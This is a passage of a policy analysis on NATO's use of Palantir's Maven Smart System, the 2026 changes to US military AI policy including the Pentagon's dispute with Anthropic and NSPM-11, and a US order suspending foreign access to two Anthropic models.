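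Data intake is the best documented step. The team connected 15 existing systems to the platform in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). A state that gives NATO intelligence can restrict its use, and Lubecke said that NATO staff write these restrictions into the software. If a state tags a commercial image "not for targeting", the tag can keep the image out of the targeting tools, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". This national caveat works without anyone having to remember it, and it probably relies on ordinary NATO standards. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the platform complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778, which cover how to write a security label and how to bind it to a piece of data.

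A tag on an image may not protect what people learn from it. If an analyst sees a bunker in a restricted image and records its location, the targeting tools could offer it as a target unless the new entry inherits the restriction. Lubecke said the protection stays with the data as it moves between NATO's systems, but he did not say whether it extends to conclusions drawn from the data.

The confidence cut-off used in object detection affects every later step. In a hypothetical example, a program searches a day's imagery for missile launchers and passes candidates to an officer on a ten-hour shift. With a cut-off of 90 percent, it passes 40, and the officer can spend 15 minutes on each. With a cut-off of 60 percent, it passes 300, and the officer has two minutes for each. Both versions satisfy a rule that an officer must approve every target, but the approval is a much weaker check in the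 second. SHAPE's announcement names models from Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one, both best known in AI for language models. It does not identify the software that would detect objects in images.

Palantir calls the shared data model an ontology. It defines the kinds of thing the platform can represent, their properties and the links between them, and every application uses it. If the entry for a power station has a field for the radar site it supplies but none for the hospital it also supplies, no ranking tool can take the hospital into account. NATO has some influence over the ontology because programmers and analysts from its agencies work on the platform with Palantir's engineers. David and Lubecke did not say how many of the categories came from the American version.

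The platform starts to recommend attacks when it nominates targets and matches weapons to them. David described the aim as a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which means linking one country's radar or drone to another country's gun. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes how Palantir's general platform can do this. In one example from a company representative, the platform sent a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Some European militaries are further ahead than others in making these links. In NATO's case, member states would own nearly all the weapons, so a state could decline to connect its own.

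Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that a human stays in the loop but that the system adapts "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal limits. She was describing Palantir's product in general, and her account leaves the customer to decide how much to automate. The customer for MSS NATO is the alliance, whose members set different thresholds. If the platform has one approval rule for all members, an ally that wants a stricter rule has to persuade the others or apply its own separately before its forces fire.

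Lubecke has given the clearest view of where a human belongs. He told AFCEA that in future autonomous warfare, machines must communicate directly with each other and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome if the fight goes badly. Some allied governments would instead start by asking when a machine may act without a human. Lubecke's remark is about the future of warfare and is not evidence of how anyone has configured MSS NATO, but he is one of the two people in charge of the system.

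David said the platform controls access by each user's identity, so it can presumably attach a name to each action. A log might show who approved a strike and when, but omit how long that person looked at the evidence or which version of a model supplied the label. An investigator could then establish who authorised the strike but not why the software was wrong.

### What NATO controls and what Palantir controls

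In mid-October 2026 Ukraine reported that military satellite terminals run by the American company SpaceX had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. Reporters then asked Palantir whether the same could happen to NATO.

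Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Europe, replied, "There are no kill switches." He said that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch the software off remotely, and that customers decide whether Palantir employees help run it. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that any employees who did so would be citizens of the country concerned and hold its security clearance. David similarly told AFCEA that the NATO version runs on NATO's servers in NATO's data centre, and that NATO controls all software revisions and updates.

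Mosley sells the software and David runs the programme, but they are probably right on this point. SpaceX operates the satellites that Ukraine's terminals depend on, whereas MSS NATO would keep running on NATO's own machines if its supplier stopped supporting it.

The F-35 is a closer comparison, because there too the more likely danger is that the supplier stops sending updates. NATO can refuse Palantir's updates but depends on Palantir to write them. Without updates, security faults would go unrepaired, and connections to the 15 outside systems would break one by one as those systems changed. Mosley said that many customers operate the software independently, which would slow the decline. It is unclear how long NATO's small team could keep the software working.

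Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) warns that European forces depend on the United States, whose legal and commercial frameworks do not necessarily match European interests. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies control abroad, but it would reach little of NATO's data if, as Palantir maintains, the company holds none. American export rules would be harder to avoid. Washington applied them to Ukraine's Storm Shadow missiles and might use them to hold back updates, which Mosley's assurance about kill switches does not cover.

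The fear of lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too expensive, has less to do with Washington. NATO staff have built about 50 applications on the platform, and David expects hundreds of people to be building them by the end of 2026. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and the UK have connected their products, and a NATO innovation programme chose ten more prototypes from 425 submissions. This gives NATO more control over what the platform does and lets European firms take part. But every new application relies on Palantir's data model, so NATO would have to rebuild or convert each one before moving to another supplier. The allies could reduce this cost by requiring that applications and data also work on other platforms, but it is unclear whether their contract with Palantir does so.

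NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich of the US Air Force, defends the choice by saying he has "yet to find anything" that combines such varied data as flexibly. He was speaking to Reuters, whose article The Jerusalem Post carried as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. In *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, the French researchers Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) agree that Europe fell behind but see this as the problem. They write that a lack of large technology companies and fragmented systems left Europe "entirely dependent on non-European players" for platforms and de facto standards in military AI.

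### What individual allies plan

NATO's purchase covers its own headquarters, so each member state still decides what its national forces use. The larger European allies have made different choices, as Reuters reported in October and November 2026.

| State | Position on Palantir | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Has not adopted Maven; the head of its cyber command ruled it out in April 2026 | Deploy a platform from 2027, from a shortlist that excludes Palantir |
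| France | Has not adopted Maven | Field an operational version of its own platform, Arcadia, by mid-2027 |
| Netherlands | Uses some Palantir software | Find a European alternative within two years |
| UK | Its defence ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2025 | No replacement announced in the Reuters reports |

The German commander thought it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that no customer has to give them access. A person familiar with the German shortlist told Reuters that none of the candidates would match Palantir, but they would be good enough, keep the data under national control and cover about 80 percent of what is needed within a year. As in the bargaining example, even a modest system would strengthen Germany's position, but only once it is in service.

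France has gone further by planning to test Arcadia in a NATO exercise in June 2026, and its army has developed a language model for staff officers called Berthier (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). General Patrick Justel of the French Army staff described the choice as whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. In July, President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration that named Arcadia as the starting point for a European "sovereign digital backbone" for defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). The German shortlist suggests that Berlin may still buy something else.

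Smaller countries also have doubts about Palantir. Denmark is looking for local alternatives, and Switzerland, which is not a NATO member, has rejected the company's bids at least nine times over security concerns, according to Euronews (2026). A British parliamentary report called Palantir's programs an "unacceptable point of weakness" for the government, even though the defence ministry is a committed customer.

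It is not yet clear whether the European products are good enough. The German company Helsing unveiled military intelligence software in November and is ready to supply a first version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). But Loïc Mougeolle, head of the French competitor Comand AI, concedes that European military software is not yet world-class, and a researcher at the British think tank RUSI calls its quality an "open question" in The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). The Danish company Systematic is further along. NATO began deploying its land command software under a 2024 contract, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Marks Milestones in Land Command and Control Modernization* (2025), so the alliance has at least one European supplier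 at the same headquarters.

Palantir mainly responds that its software has been proven in war. Ukraine uses Maven widely, and the Pentagon used it against Iran in 2026, reportedly to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Mosley still hopes to win over Germany. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has been blunter, accusing European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Combat experience is a strong argument that a system works under pressure, but the cut-off and the length of the queue begin to matter at an average of one target every 86 seconds.

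### How a platform differs from an interface

MSS NATO is a shared platform for the people who work in NATO's headquarters, but a state that keeps its own software can meet it through an interface. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, who is responsible for military mobility at NATO, said in a newspaper interview that members may choose other software if they make sure it connects to NATO's. (The only source for this is a summary, Particle News' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*.)

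If Germany buys its own platform and connects it to NATO's, a German brigade will receive a proposed target from a NATO headquarters as a message. German software will then apply German cut-offs and ask whichever officer German rules require. To decline the target, the brigade only has to decline the message. A German officer posted to Brunssum, however, works inside MSS NATO, with the same labels, ranking and approval screen as American colleagues. Much of what the brigade is asked to attack will have come through that screen, so the platform's defaults influence which targets reach German commanders but do not determine what the commanders do about them.

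An ally that disagrees about a cut-off can change its own program if the allies share only an interface, whereas a platform delivers all the defaults together. To change one, the ally has to know it exists, get permission to alter it and perhaps persuade others who share it.

The platform also changes faster than STANAGs do. Lubecke contrasted his team's cycles of days to weeks with the "incremental, really hard progress" of the network standards that grew out of Afghanistan, though he said the team was still pursuing STANAGs. Soldiers benefit from that speed, but it can leave governments less time to object. A state can study a STANAG and enter a reservation before adopting it, whereas a software update that lowers a confidence cut-off could reach 10,000 users before most governments knew about it. NATO's control over updates protects the allies from Palantir, but it does not by itself give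 any one ally a say over NATO's own team.

A shared platform can also protect a small state's rule better than an interface can. If Norway sends an image marked "not for targeting" through an interface, it has to trust the receiving country's software and users to respect the mark. On a shared platform, the same software can enforce the mark for everyone.

### Whether MSS NATO carries a norm

For an American authority threshold, the evidence on MSS NATO is thin on all three conditions: preference, difficulty and conduct.

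The German cyber commander objected to private employees having access to data, and the Dutch want a European supplier. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, raised questions about data protection, who would train the AI, and whether different platforms could work together. None of these public objections concerns who approves a strike. Some allies do want stricter human control than the American directive requires, and Washington has since loosened its policy. But without knowing NATO's setting, nobody can tell whether it departs from what those allies want.

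The difficulty condition is partly met. Officers in a NATO headquarters cannot replace its common software with their own, but Germany and France have shown that a national force can stay out. Staying out would become harder if connecting to NATO's platform required using NATO's data model as well as its message formats, but no published rule requires the data model so far.

There is no evidence about conduct. SHAPE has described how staff used the platform in exercises, partly to automate scripts and the opposing side's responses. The platform is also accredited for real missions, but SHAPE's announcements do not describe any strike that used it.

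The restriction on images comes closer to passing, though here the norm travels from the smaller ally to the dominant one. An American targeting officer at SHAPE might well want to use an image that another state has withheld from targeting. The software would make that difficult, and the officer would have to find other evidence or leave the target alone. Lubecke said he can restrict images in this way, but he did not say how many carry such a tag or whether anyone at SHAPE can remove it.

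## How US military AI policy changed in 2026 and what that meant for allies

While NATO's headquarters were learning to use an American targeting platform, the United States was rewriting the policies that NATO had used as a model for its own. It did not need the allies' agreement.

How much such a change affects an ally depends on what the ally adopted. A sentence copied into its own policy stays there after Washington deletes the original, but if the ally runs American software, an update may bring in the new policy without any document that its lawyers would think to read.

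### The January strategy and "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). Its main theme is speed. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want.

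Hegseth's memorandum also changed the meaning of "responsible AI". The Pentagon had used the term for putting the 2020 principles into practice, which meant that its own people would exercise judgment, test their systems and be able to shut them down. Hegseth did not mention those principles. He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy sets out what an AI company forbids customers to do with its models. He gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

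The two meanings are compatible, since an official can thoroughly test a model that has no usage policy. But the newer meaning moves most of the duties from the department to the supplier.

"Lawful" also means different things in different countries. Suppose American and British staff officers share a planning tool, and someone asks it to lay out an anti-personnel minefield. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, so the request may be lawful for the American, but the British officer could face prosecution at home. If the supplier's usage policy banned work on landmines, the tool would help neither officer. Under an "any lawful use" contract it can help the American, so Britain has to find another way to keep its own officers from taking part.

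The contract language could affect allies even though it binds a supplier only to the Pentagon and gives allies no rights or duties. The Pentagon often buys equipment on an ally's behalf, and Hegseth's order covers any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, so an ally that buys this way may get the same terms. A company may also find it cheaper to maintain one military version of a model than several, and would probably build it for its largest customer. In either case, the ally could keep its own rules but would have to enforce them itself.

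The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is such a requirement, and previously only the deputy secretary could waive its senior reviews. There is no public sign that the board has acted on the directive, and Hegseth may not have had it in mind.

Allies appear in a single sentence of the strategy, in which Hegseth promises to "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights" they can offer.

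### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would not accept unlimited lawful use. In contract negotiations in February, it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it.

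On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Klare notes that many federal agencies kept using Claude in the meantime.

There is a good democratic argument for Hegseth's position. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a company's board. Commanders also don't want to learn during an operation that a supplier disapproves of it. Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons was largely that current models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets with no person checking. A government could accept that argument and still think its own testers should judge whether the models are reliable enough.

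In the dispute, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was closer to what several European governments want than the Pentagon's position was. But the limit was company policy, which Anthropic could have dropped at any time without consulting the German or Dutch government, and its limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Allies that had counted on American suppliers to keep such limits in place were relying on a safeguard they had no right to.

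The ban itself could affect allies more directly, because some of the Pentagon's contractors and suppliers are European. A British company that sells one product to both the Pentagon and the British Army might have to take Claude out of it for both customers. It is unclear how many firms were in that position or what they did.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump turned the new approach into presidential policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American personnel depend. Suppliers may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly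 acted against the policy, and end any work those companies do as subcontractors, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

Several allies want similar control over their software, which is one reason Germany and France are planning their own platforms. The United States can write that control into its contracts because it is the suppliers' most important customer.

The clause covers only systems that Americans depend on. A company could comply with it and still be able to disable the version it sells to Norway, and Washington could use export rules to hold back an ally's updates. Palantir already says that neither it nor the US government can shut off NATO's system, so Norway might well get the same clause in its own contract, but it could not get one that bound the US government.

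NSPM-11 mentions allies once, in a passage on foreign threats. Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American national or economic security. The secretary of state is to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The passage is presumably about China and other rivals, since allies are to receive the findings, but its literal wording would also cover an allied law that burdened American AI companies.

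The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which referred to "protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" and required the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. Trump's memorandum protects constitutional rights and the privacy of American citizens but does not mention human rights, although NATO's principle of lawfulness does. The memorandum refers to "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors disregard it.

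Klare nevertheless reads NSPM-11 as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy because the memorandum demands rigorous testing, bans unlawful surveillance and provides for ending contracts. He is right that the testing language is new for this administration. The memorandum also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's principle of governability. However, Trump also ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without saying which barriers are necessary. The provision on contracts restrains suppliers, not the military.

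### Whether the Pentagon has reissued Directive 3000.09

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. By early December, the latest public version was still the one the U.S. Department of Defense issued in January 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released. The two rounds of senior approval and the phrase about human judgment remain in the public version.

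Allies therefore cannot tell whether the policy they know is still in use. It was already hard to see how the Pentagon applied it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries, whose governments might then restrict American bases or overflights (Gallego 2026). He added that an adversary could try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He also asked whether the United States had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory, and how often. His case for paying attention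 to allied rules appeals to American self-interest, which is probably more persuasive in Washington in 2026 than an appeal to shared values.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that American forces obey all US laws and established policies, and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further human action. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which would not reassure a Dutch officer who wants someone to look at each target.

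The revision could also make the rules stricter in one respect. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, targeting platforms could become subject to senior reviews from which they are probably exempt today. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends smaller changes, mainly tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

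Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons at scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new four-star command, which is to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, to start operating. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". It includes nothing like the directive's phrase on human judgment, though this omission proves little because a mission statement is not a rule on the use of force. But if the new directive is still unpublished when the command begins work, allies will encounter its drones in joint operations before they have read the policy that governs them.

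### How far the Pentagon followed its own guidance

Allies that copied American policy might also ask whether the United States had carried it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, partly answered that question on 14 October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the Pentagon's responsible AI programme. The programme began with the 2020 principles and added a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022.

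Officials told GAO that the council coordinating the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter saying who does what or how often it meets. By February 2026, the unit that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) also notes in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Bot Mutiny adds that officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

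GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

| Question about the project | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the department's responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
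| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Has the component set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine had |

GAO warned that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the department. The components answered in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, and the council stopped meeting while Biden was still president. The neglect therefore began before the policy changed, and some of its causes were ordinary, such as competing work on a generative AI toolkit.

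The US Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which falls short of the Pentagon's own principle of traceability. If the US Air Force cannot get better information from American suppliers, a smaller allied air force buying the same models is unlikely to.

The staffing shortage also affects NATO, because the Pentagon's responsible AI team helped it make its own edition of the American toolkit. With seven vacancies, the team has little time to keep that edition current. NATO can maintain the checklist itself, but then it will no longer get American practice, good or bad, through it.

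### The argument from broken assumptions

Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder make the fullest European complaint in a November 2026 brief for the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security, ICDS (2026). They argue that the alliance's common approach to military AI always depended on American leadership. Washington promoted global norms for responsible use, some Europeans pursued similar aims through their own initiatives, and the allies agreed on a set of principles. Europeans then assumed that American policy would stay within that consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with it.

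According to the brief, the United States in Trump's second term "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. Washington now puts speed first, while Europeans want to integrate AI safely, transparently and accountably. Eglit and colleagues conclude that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States, and should build a complete AI industry of their own.

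Their first assumption, about policy, has largely failed. The January strategy accepts risks from imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to minimise unintended consequences, even though the United States has not withdrawn from NATO's principles. Whether their second assumption, about the weapons themselves, has also failed depends on what suppliers have since changed, because a new policy memorandum does not remove safety features from existing missiles. The brief's account of American policy is not enough to settle that question.

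European governments could also have used contracts instead of relying on assumptions. A government that buys a targeting system can require that the software log each approval and keep a setting for human confirmation, and that the supplier give notice of any change to either. Those terms would still apply after a change of policy in Washington, at least until the supplier needed an export licence. NATO's principles are too general to set such requirements, but a buyer can turn them into specific contract terms. Most of this does not require a European rival to the largest AI companies.

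### Whether any allied system has changed

There is no public evidence that the 2026 policies have changed any system an ally uses. Convincing evidence would be a known change in how such a system behaves, such as an update that removed an approval step, lowered a confidence threshold or replaced a model that refused certain requests with one that did not.

MSS NATO is the obvious place to look for effects on allies. None of the models NATO's headquarters has named for it comes from Anthropic, so the ban may not have removed anything from it. But neither its cut-offs nor its approval settings were public before 2026, so if Palantir had changed a default to suit the Pentagon and NATO had accepted the update, outsiders would have no earlier setting to compare it with.

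Another reason for caution is that a weapon reflecting the new strategy may take years to reach a foreign buyer. The aircraft and munitions that allies received in 2026 were designed and approved under older rules. Software could change much sooner. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, an American command might replace the model in a shared system while an ally was still testing the previous one. The ally would then have to accept a model it had not assessed or fall behind its partner.

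Any effect will probably appear in new purchases before it appears in existing equipment. If a looser directive led designers to leave the data link out of the next radar-hunting munition, a Dutch buyer who wants an operator to confirm each target would have to pay for a special version. This prediction depends on a directive that nobody outside the Pentagon has seen.

### What still holds

NATO's principles are unchanged, which counts against the argument of Eglit and colleagues more than it may seem to. NATO cited those principles in its digital strategy of January 2026, the month of Hegseth's memorandum. Because NATO had written its own text, Washington could not edit it, but the alliance has no way to hold the United States to it.

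American law also limits how far a president or defence secretary can go. The law of war binds American forces whatever a contract permits, and "any lawful use" leaves every legal prohibition in place. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires, among other things, a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee of senior officials on the governance of advanced AI. A Senate committee has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, and the House version would instruct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls final passage uncertain.

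These laws protect allies only incidentally. The law of war, for example, does not require a person to approve each target, the issue on which allies differ most. Congress writes its rules for American forces, and allies have no vote on them.

Allies can still make their own rules, and in Britain much of the argument over them is domestic. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems, which recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and keep human control over them throughout their life. Ministers declined to adopt a definition, but repeated that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published detailed internal rules that require its organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks.

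The United States had little to do with that dispute, which began when American policy was closer to NATO's. If Britain loosened its safeguards now to field weapons faster, fear of Russia could explain the decision just as well as American influence. Britain's rules do give it something to compare an American system with. A British official who has assessed a model's risks can at least notice that an update has changed it, if the supplier reports the update.

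Other governments have continued to support the principles after the United States stopped. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, part of a series the Dutch started in The Hague in 2023. Thirty-five of them signed a non-binding declaration that stressed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries including the United States had endorsed a milder text.

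The American absence makes the summit a useful but weak test of where the allies' views came from. If they had adopted the principles only to please Washington, they would have had no reason to sign a firmer version a month after Hegseth's strategy. Their signatures support the view that France, Britain and others already held most of these opinions when NATO borrowed the American wording. But signing was easy, and it does not show what they would do if the only targeting system good enough for their forces followed a different rule.

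## Access to American AI models and the export order of June 2026

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, usually runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. Customers use it over the internet and never hold a copy. For an ally, such a model is a controlled component, like the codes for American nuclear locks or the data files for the F-35, but the supplier can withdraw it from every user in one evening. In 2025 the US government began promoting American AI abroad as a complete package. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from all foreigners, including allies, and nobody could use them for two weeks.

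### What the export programme sells

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Steptoe. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for trade, said in an International Trade Administration announcement that it would help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The programme is now called American SI Exports because the administration calls AI "Super Intelligence".

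The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to apply together. Each group must offer all five layers of an AI system, and the call sets conditions for each layer. The term "country of concern" is a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, data centres, cloud services | At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American |
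| Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier from a country of concern |
| AI models | Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model |
| Security | No supplier from a country of concern; measures should match American standards, such as NIST's, or "comparable frameworks" |
| Applications, including defence | No supplier from a country of concern |

A foreign company can supply the model, or most of the hardware, only as a "National Champion" and only in a package for its own country. With the Commerce Department's approval, France could buy a package built around a closed model from the French company Mistral, but Germany could not. The rule is looser for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Germany could buy a package with one of Mistral's open-weight models if an American company deployed and supported it.

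These conditions mostly concern ownership and hardly cover what a model may do or who must approve its actions. Any norms on those matters would come with the products. The benefits in the call go to the sellers, who may get introductions to foreign governments, faster export licensing and help with federal financing. Even a selected package is not guaranteed an export licence, so neither its sellers nor its buyers can count on one.

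Allies take part in the programme only as customers. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November and that American diplomats will offer them to foreign governments from a "menu". The list includes only sellers, so it does not show which allies will buy.

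Some allies have joined Pax Silica, a related American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among its first signatories in December 2025. A year later the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, though Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that questions remain about how Washington will pay for its commitments. Qatar, another US partner, reached a separate deal in November that allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

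The same department made chips harder to get for other friendly countries that month. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do, so an American cloud company in Bangkok can get the chips more easily than a Thai one, although Thailand is a treaty ally. The rule may well reduce smuggling, but it also makes Thai customers more likely to run their AI on an American company's servers.

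At a summit in India in February 2026, the administration offered its allies "sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sovereign AI usually means AI that a state controls for itself. A package could give an ally a data centre on its own soil, but the model running there would still be subject to American export law.

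### The order and its eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

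At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

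| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, release | Users worldwide | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June, order | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June, partial approval | Nobody | Some US organisations |
| 30 June, order lifted | Users worldwide, from 1 July | Some US organisations, with talks under way on other partners, including foreign ones |

American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Allied power companies and hospitals, which face many of the same attackers, were not in that group.

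American officials reportedly refused Britain an exemption. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a British request, so it is unclear how far any talks went. As Anthropic described it, the order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who was astonished that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from the best American models.

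On 25 June, while the order was still in force, the United States announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Three weeks earlier, in NSPM-11, Trump had told agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system that American personnel depended on, but allies had no such assurance from Washington.

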